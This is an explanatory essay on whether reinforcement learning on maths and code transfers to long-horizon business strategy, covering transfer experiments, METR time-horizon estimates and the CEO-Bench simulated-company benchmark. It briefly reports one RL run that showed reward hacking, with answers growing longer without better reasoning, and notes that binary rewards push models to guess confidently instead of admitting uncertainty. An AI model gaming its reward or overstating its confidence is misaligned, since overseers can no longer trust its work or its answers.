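*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. Gains usually carried over better in models trained with RL than in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

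The models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had received only pre-training, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, while another used RL and received a reward for each correct final answer. The scores are percentages:

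| Test | Before | Imitating solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions got worse at programming, following instructions and conversation. Imitation pushes a model towards every word of someone else's text, including words that have nothing to do with solving the problem. RL reinforces the model's own successful attempts, so it can improve results with smaller changes. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's internal activity and word choices less than imitation did. The words RL affected most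 included "But" and "So", which often mark a step in an argument.

ACPBench tests planning, which seems the skill most relevant to an executive, but only with short, self-contained problems. Both methods raised the score by more than 50 points, so the gain didn't depend on RL. The untrained model's score of 10.7 per cent may be low partly because it often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

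*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, later tested Huan's RL model on a writing benchmark. It scored 1.2, while Qwen's own chat version of the 14-billion-weight model scored 7.2. Training on mathematics alone had evidently not prepared the model for writing, which executives do a lot of.

### Changing the questions and the reward separately

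Training on mathematics usually differs from training on conversation in both the questions and the reward, so if one works better, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, with the same RL algorithm. Each copy was trained on 5,000 prompts, which were either competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or ordinary requests to a chatbot.

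For mathematics and web questions, they tried both a verifier, which checks only the final answer, and a reward model, which scores the whole response without seeing the correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer, so they used only the reward model for those. All scores are percentages, and the last two columns give the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older version of GPT-4:

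| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
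| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics and code by similar amounts. On MATH500, training on chat prompts worked almost as well as training on mathematics problems, although only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on mathematics with a verifier had a small advantage on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3 per cent against 11.7.

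In conversation, however, the gains from training with a verifier were large but levelled off far below those from training on chat prompts with a reward model. More checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. A verifier checks only the final answer, so training with one doesn't reward clarity, tact or completeness.

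The training may mostly have brought out skills in mathematics and code that the model already had, rather than producing broad transfer. A thousand chat prompts were enough for most of the gain in both subjects, but that seems too few to teach either one. The gains were also much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already received training after pre-training. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to about 47 per cent with either mathematics or chat prompts. This evidence suggests that how much a model gains depends heavily on what it learned earlier.

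The conversation scores also call for some caution because another language model judged the answers. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval 2 scores fell to 21.9 per cent for chat training and 8.9 per cent for mathematics with a verifier, though chat training stayed ahead. More importantly, the reward model was trained on human preferences, and the judging was also based on which answer was preferable. A similar reward model for business plans would have the same weakness as a board that scores plans on sight, and training with it could make a bad plan more convincing.

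Tencent's researchers also found that training on checkable tasks alone wasn't enough for good conversation. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and science, and another on those subjects plus general requests, using a reward model to score the answers to the general requests. The second copy did only slightly better on MATH500, with 87.8 per cent against 86.8, but much better on Arena-Hard, a test of conversation, with 84.8 per cent against 71.5.

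However, the Tencent team had much less success than Yin's when training on general requests alone. The model's responses got longer but its reasoning didn't improve, and the team stopped the run after about 150 steps. Yin's team trained for 60 steps and capped each response at 3,072 tokens, while Tencent's allowed much longer responses as training went on. Either difference might explain why only one team saw severe reward hacking. Mixing in mathematics and science reduced the problem, perhaps because writing at length doesn't raise the reward on those tasks. Checkable tasks may therefore be useful in training an AI executive even if they teach it little about business.

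### Variety and amount of practice

Amodei expects general skill to emerge once RL covers a broad enough mixture of tasks. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale in *RLVE* (2026). They built 400 environments, each a program that generates one type of problem and checks the answers. The problems included sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles, finding integrals and planning a route that visits every point on a map exactly once. When a model got at least 90 per cent right at one difficulty level, the program introduced harder problems.

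The researchers set 50 environments aside for testing and trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models did better on the test environments when they had trained on more environments. A single environment can generate endless problems, so the advantage came from variety, not the amount of data. This is evidence for Ngo's view that broad practice builds skills a model can use elsewhere.

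They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on all 400 environments. The model's developers had already given it so much RL that more of the same hardly helped. Training on the environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing.

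Practice on artificial puzzles modestly improved performance on established tests, but all of those tests had answers that a program could mark. The same people designed both the training environments and the 50 test environments, so the new puzzles may have had more in common with the training puzzles than their subjects suggest. They left environments without verifiable rewards to future work, partly because it is hard to define and control the difficulty of a task such as creative writing. A suite of invented companies would raise the same problem, since it isn't obvious whether handling a price war is harder than handling a strike.

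### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

If RL can only bring out abilities that a model gained in pre-training, it could never make an AI executive a better strategist than its pre-training allowed. Researchers test whether RL has this limit by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 measures its reliability and pass@256 roughly measures what it can do at all.

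Suppose a base model, which has had only pre-training, has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 92 per cent, because 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. Suppose RL then raises the chance to 50 per cent for the first problem and lowers it to zero for the second. Pass@1 rises to 25 per cent, while pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The average attempt is now far more likely to succeed, but the model can solve only one of the two problems.

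In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

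Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. They concluded that current RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. But training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions could expand the range of problems it could solve.

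Other experiments found new abilities on tasks that pre-training had covered less well. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), staged RL training brought a model to a 100 per cent success rate on a family of artificial problems that required unfamiliar strategies. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model needed only 16 attempts to find short, valid solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. The model had combined basic steps into reusable shortcuts, which also worked on one type of problem that training had never required it to solve. But in related experiments, such strategies emerged only if pre-training had already organised the basic steps into procedures.

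Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL within that range improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue's experiments. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, improved both measures and helped with problems of up to 20 operations. The benefit disappeared when the RL problems were much too hard.

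They also tested whether the skill carried over to the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a story about teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When none or only 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data came from the new setting, the models failed there, even after RL on problems from both settings. When 1 per cent did, RL worked well even on the hardest problems, although the pre-training examples were very simple. A large model has probably seen enough about public business problems for RL to build on, but perhaps not enough about the private politics of a boardroom. However, the models tested had only 100 million weights, and the 1 per cent threshold may not hold for larger ones.

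Executives constantly have to combine separate skills, and the evidence conflicts on whether RL can teach models to do this. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL could teach models to combine skills they already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to solve several algebra problems in sequence, using each result in the next. RL taught the model to solve longer chains if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement if the fine-tuning had included only the separate problems, even though the model could solve each one. A model that can read accounts and assess a rival might therefore still need practice at doing both in one decision.

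A few examples from a stronger model can help RL increase the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt mathematics problems many times to find those it rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they showed it a stronger model's reasoning on 20 of these problems and then continued with RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The experiment doesn't show that RL alone creates new reasoning, since some of the reasoning came from the stronger model. It is also unclear who could provide such examples for strategy.

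On balance, these results suggest that RL can add ability when a model already has the necessary parts and sometimes succeeds. RL would be useful to a company even if it only brought out abilities the model already had. In mathematics, a model can make 256 attempts at a problem and a program can pick out the correct one. A company can't try 256 strategies, so a good strategy that a model proposes once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can recognise it. Raising the chance from 1 in 256 to 1 in 2 would make the model much more useful, but RL can do this directly only if something can score the strategies.

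### Why scores rise together

The controlled experiments mostly use small models. Comparisons of the largest models are less controlled, but they show whether those strong in one domain are usually strong in others.

In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds a few underlying factors that explain most of the differences between models. One factor explained far more than any other, and models that scored highly on it tended to do well on tests in many subjects. Models that scored highly on a second factor were strong at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics and images, while low-scoring models had the opposite profile. Burnham called this second factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored so highly on it.

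A general skill could produce the main factor, but so could a company that trains its models for every benchmark at once. Suppose a developer releases five models, and separate teams raise mathematics, programming and negotiation scores by ten points with each release. No team's work helps another's. If chance also moves each score with a standard deviation of five points, the steady improvement contributes a variance of 200 and chance adds 25. The correlation between any two subjects is then:

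200 ÷ (200 + 25) ≈ 0.89

One factor would account for about 93 per cent of the variation in the three scores, even though nothing had transferred between them. Real developers also use larger models and more pre-training data, which can improve many skills together without RL on one skill helping the others. Burnham asked whether skills generalise well or developers work to raise all the benchmark scores at once. The second factor suggests that developers' choices matter at least somewhat, since a single general skill wouldn't give one company's models such a distinctive pattern of scores.

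METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has compared domains by models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR mainly measures horizons on software tasks, but in July 2025 it estimated them for several other domains from existing benchmarks. The leading models had horizons of around an hour or more on many programming and reasoning tests. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly.

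Models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison between domains is more useful than the absolute levels. It shows that an hour-long horizon in one domain doesn't guarantee a similar horizon in another, even when the same model works on a computer in both. The similar growth rates could come from a shared general skill, but growing budgets and practice in each domain would also explain them. Differences between benchmarks affect the estimates too, because some tests are easier to automate and some give a model poor tools. The measure also doesn't capture how far ahead a model plans.

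To tell whether the largest models improve at a skill through transfer or because they are also trained on it directly, a developer would have to leave a whole domain out of post-training and see whether performance in that domain still rose. Commercial developers have little reason to do this with their best models, because customers want all the skills.

### How far this is from strategy

Nearly all the tasks in the controlled experiments fit into a single prompt and a single response. The model has the relevant information or can recall it, and its answer doesn't change the next question. Yin and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work. About 10 per cent of their chat prompts were about business and finance, but it is far easier to test whether a model can write a good answer about business than whether it can run a business.

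Transfer was also weaker for tasks less like the training. In Yin's experiment, mathematics training matched chat training on code but fell far behind it in conversation, and Huan's mathematics-trained model did very badly at writing. Strategy over years seems even less like mathematics than conversation or writing, so RL on mathematics and code alone is unlikely to produce a good strategist unless pre-training has already supplied most of the skill.

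Training on checkable tasks should help with some parts of the job more than others. A model that has learned to check its work could find a contradiction in a sales forecast, test whether a merger still makes sense at a higher interest rate, or identify the assumption a plan depends on. These tasks resemble mathematics because the model can tell when a step is wrong. Training on mathematics gives a model much less practice at deciding whom to believe, or how long to persist with a plan after two bad years.

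Verifiable rewards can teach habits that are harmful in business. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know". A chief executive who always gave a confident answer on such weak evidence could ruin a firm. Developers can fix this problem by rewarding well-calibrated probabilities, as they do in training on forecasting questions, or by giving credit for requests for more information. But the second fix requires someone to decide how much the information is worth, which in a real company depends on what competitors do while the firm waits.

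The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights, and larger ones may transfer skills better. That would fit Amodei's report of substantial generalisation at Anthropic. A developer could test his claim by training one of two copies of a large model on mathematics and code, then having both run the same simulated companies. If the trained copy made better long-term decisions over enough runs to average out luck, and neither copy had practised on similar simulations, that would be direct evidence of transfer to strategy.

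## Whether a long task is a chain of short ones

Weak transfer from mathematics to strategy would matter less if developers could split an executive's long projects into short tasks that models already do well. Opening a factory, for example, means finding a site, getting permits, ordering machines and hiring staff, and each of these breaks down into smaller jobs. If a long task is only a series of steps, a system that is reliable enough at each step can complete the whole task. Developers could then train models on the individual steps, for which examples are plentiful and feedback is quick.

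Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then:

H = ln s ÷ ln p

For a success rate of one half, this gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest tasks the model can complete at that success rate ten times longer. The same arithmetic makes late rewards rare, but here it supports the optimists' case.

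Neither assumption holds for most real work. An agent can notice a mistake and repair it. If it makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Mistakes can also spread. An agent that enters the wrong exchange rate at the top of a budget will get every later figure wrong, even if it does all the later sums correctly.

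### Carrying out someone else's plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep carrying out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given all the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the words, it could fail only in execution.

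All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99 per cent accurate on every turn, it would have had about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69. Larger models completed more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

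The models' accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversations so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made, and making them larger didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. One might expect it from training on next-token prediction, since a text full of errors will probably continue with more errors. People, though, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

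Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh. Removing the history also helped ordinary models, but some long tasks, such as running a company, require remembering earlier decisions.

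The study also measured how many additions a model could do in one response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though all three models are now old. By the formula, GPT-5 was right about 99.99 per cent of the time at each step and Gemini about 99.8 per cent. Few short tests could detect that difference, but it let GPT-5 do about 18 times as many additions. Sinha and colleagues say that long real-world tasks require success at this task but also require more, since they offer many possible actions and often several good plans.

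### Practising on longer and longer chains

The formula implies that more practice on single steps should be enough to improve performance on long tasks. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *H1* by linking school mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and a girl saving for it needs another $5. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in each letter that a boy writes to two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The model received a reward only if the last number was right.

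Before this training, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1 per cent. To describe the difference, Motwani and colleagues split reliability into two parts:

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the chance that everything is still correct after problem j, p is the model's reliability on a single problem, and σⱼ is its reliability at the extra work that depth j requires, such as keeping track of earlier results and using the right one. For the second problem, σⱼ is about 0.51, so having to carry one answer forward roughly halved the model's chance of success.

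They then compared several ways of training the model with the same amount of computing. The table shows the percentage of chains solved:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Chains of one to five, in order | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

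Training on single problems improved the model's performance on them but barely helped with chains. Training only on chains of five failed because the model so rarely earned a reward. The last method, a curriculum, worked much better because each stage made success at the next length common enough to learn from. Motwani and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the number of attempts needed to learn from full-length chains grows exponentially with their length, but only as a power of the length with a curriculum.

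The curriculum also helped on some harder tests. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it raised the score from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, whereas ordinary RL on single problems raised it to 6.9. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, though accuracy on geometry fell slightly. The curriculum-trained model also solved more chains of six to eight problems than the original model when both models had 128 attempts. In Yue's experiments, by contrast, base models caught up after enough attempts, so this result suggests that the curriculum taught the model something new.

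Developers have many short problems and few long ones, so the method is attractive for tasks with little data. Motwani and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used more short chains and fewer long ones, although training then took more computing. A program can work out the answer to any of their chains because each school problem in it has a known answer. Strategy is different because nobody has a stock of business decisions with known answers to link together. The prompt also lists the problems in the right order and shows how each depends on the one before, whereas a company usually has to work out both for itself.

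### Measuring tasks by human time

Real tasks don't come divided into countable steps, which is why METR measures them by human working time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families. METR times people doing a task or, if it has no such timing, estimates how long they would need. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

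P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. This fits the idea of a chain. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) made the idea more exact. It showed that a simpler curve fitted METR's data about as well. This curve assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, so if it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth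 of four-hour ones.

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the task, and that agents recover badly from their mistakes.

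People seemed to do better on very long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would give them a success rate of about 6 per cent at 12 hours. In METR's data it was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that combining results from people of different abilities would produce the same pattern, even if each person's risk was constant.

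Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. The difference has large consequences for reliable work. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99 per cent reliable on tasks of up to about ten minutes if its risk were constant, but only up to about 37 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's curve gives a 99 per cent horizon some twenty times longer than Hamilton's, and Ord says the data can't show which is right. A company that needs very few failures therefore can't learn much from a 50% horizon.

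Even the conclusion that risk falls during a task may be wrong. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours, with constant risk within each task. The overall success rate is then 72 per cent at one hour and 25 per cent at ten. By ten hours, nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the risk seems to have fallen although it never changed within any task.

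*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated attempts to separate these possibilities. If the risk is constant, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at an equally tricky task four times as long. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should therefore be a quarter of its usual horizon. If the risk fell during a task, that length would be even shorter, because the model would have to get through the risky beginning four times. But in an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the usual horizon was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long as that length.

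This could mean that the risk rises during a task, as it did for models that self-conditioned on their errors, or that the time a human takes is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Zhao leaves the question open, and the result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also cites a finding that in 83 per cent of cases a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. This suggests that many long tasks may contain something a particular model can't do, rather than just more chances for random slips, in which case carrying out the other steps more reliably wouldn't help.

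Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for models rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

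### How fast the horizon has grown

In 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of its January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. That same month Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Weeks later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. She wrote that her forecast already looked much too low.

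The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to guess how long those would take people. Claude Mythos Preview later scored at least 16 hours, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements with that suite are unreliable above 16 hours.

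METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, makes the same point in its title and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

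Horizons are also shorter on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, although OpenAI's estimates and METR's aren't strictly comparable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart, including the AI Futures Project's, which start from its straight line, greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. But OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly, from success rates of only 23 and 13 per cent in March.

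### Sixteen hours of work and three years of waiting

A 16-hour horizon measures how much work a model can do, not how far ahead it can plan. A board might take four hours to decide whether to build a plant, and not know for three years whether it chose well. Measured by human working time, that is a four-hour task, well within the horizon of the best models. But METR scored all its original tasks automatically, and nobody can do that for the board's decision on the day it is made.

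Those tasks differed from business in other ways too. Ord notes that they involved no other agents and that resource limits were lax. A company that builds a plant, by contrast, may find that its rival has built one as well, that its best engineer has left and that the bank wants its money back.

Extending the trend doesn't remove the difference. Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, which is between eight and nine doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take about two and a half years at the recent pace, or five at the old one. A model with a 6,000-hour horizon on the kinds of task METR uses now could, for example, rewrite a bank's software to a detailed specification, and the bank could check the result with tests as soon as the work was done. That would be very valuable, but someone who knew what the bank needed would still have to write the specification. A 6,000-hour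 horizon would also be hard to measure, since a person would need three years to complete a single task for comparison.

### Choosing, dividing and changing the plan

Execution is the work left after someone has chosen a goal and divided up the task. In Sinha's experiment the researchers chose the goal and divided the task, and in Motwani's the prompt specified both. METR's new tasks come closer to testing whether models can choose a goal. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks come from AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about business, but deciding what is worth measuring is closer to an executive's work than adding up numbers is.

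OpenAI's agents show a similar difference, succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. But their lowest reported rate, 25 per cent, was for writing some kinds of software, so judgement isn't their only weakness.

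Dividing the work takes skill because the parts affect each other. Suppose a bicycle maker has one agent market a new electric model and another buy the parts. The marketing agent promises delivery in spring, since customers want to ride in summer. The purchasing agent saves 15 per cent by choosing a battery supplier that can't deliver until July. Each has done well by its own measure, but the company will miss the season. Whoever divided the work should have realised that both agents needed the same deadline.

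It is even harder to notice that a plan is wrong, because a good plan can also produce poor results for a year. An agent that self-conditions may treat its early mistakes as the normal way to proceed, while one that starts afresh each month might abandon a sound strategy after one poor quarter. Neither problem appears in tasks where the plan is always right.

Defenders of the chain view can reply that these are short tasks too. Choosing a goal might take a week, and a second model could spend an hour each month checking whether the plan still makes sense. A three-year strategy would then include 36 short reviews, each well within current horizons. But if the review in month ten recommends carrying on, the company may have to wait two more years to find out whether that was good advice, and even then it won't know what would have happened if it had stopped. Dividing a strategy into short tasks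 reduces the work in each one but not the feedback delay, so developers still lack a quick way to measure p for the steps that matter most, or to train a model to raise it.

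## How AI systems do at running companies and in politics

A simulated company gives feedback sooner than a real one, because a program can work out the consequences of a decision in minutes. CEO-Bench, the Princeton test of long-term decisions, puts a language model in charge of a fictional software firm for 500 simulated days. The firm starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is its cash at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the firm is bankrupt and the run stops.

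In July 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that only three models finished their best run with more money than they started with. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Most of the others lost money or went bankrupt. A short program that followed fixed rules and used no language model made $15.8 million.

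### How the simulated firm works

The model runs the firm by writing code. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it can search a database of the firm's records. At the start of each simulated week, the software clears the model's history and leaves only its instructions and a file of its own notes.

The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, some of which stay hidden until the model pays for market research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for the money, and they reconsider when the next bill is due. The model has to infer these preferences from sales, cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network, where unhappy customers are more likely to post.

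The number of new customers from each group depends on many things at once. In simplified form:

expected new customers = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × social media × demand surges × (advertising + word of mouth)

Because these factors multiply, a model can't easily identify which one caused a change. Suppose it cuts the support budget and the firm's reputation falls by 20 per cent, while a recession also reduces demand by 20 per cent. The same advertising now brings in 36 per cent fewer customers, and that figure alone doesn't show how much harm the cut did.

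The harm is also delayed. The cut saves money the same day, but complaints build up and satisfaction falls gradually. Customers then cancel when their bills arrive, and each cancellation further damages the firm's reputation. With investment, the firm pays first and benefits later. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before the spending paid off.

Competitors make the task harder by raising the quality customers expect. These competitors respond more strongly when the firm improves its whole product than when it improves it for one group of customers, because narrow improvements are harder to copy. The task became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitors.

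Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run. Opus 4.8 tried many things early, then became passive once it had plenty of cash, and at one point had no customers left. The older Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by cutting spending, which kept the firm in business but prevented it from growing.

Chen and colleagues also measured some of the skills behind these results. The better models forecast the firm's cash four weeks ahead more accurately and put more of their advertising money into the best channel for each group. They detected competitors sooner and used the word "if" more often in their notes. Counting "if" is a crude way to measure planning. The cash forecasts are better evidence because they can be checked against the simulator.

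### Was the comparison fair?

The rule-based program sells to one customer group at fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising, unless cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and ignores large customers and social media.

Two advantages made this program harder to beat. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it and kept the best, using the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's chance events) as in the models' runs. If the versions differed only by luck, the best of 24 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, while the best of each model's three runs would be about 0.8 above. The program also started with the information about which advertising channel worked best, whereas the models had to find it.

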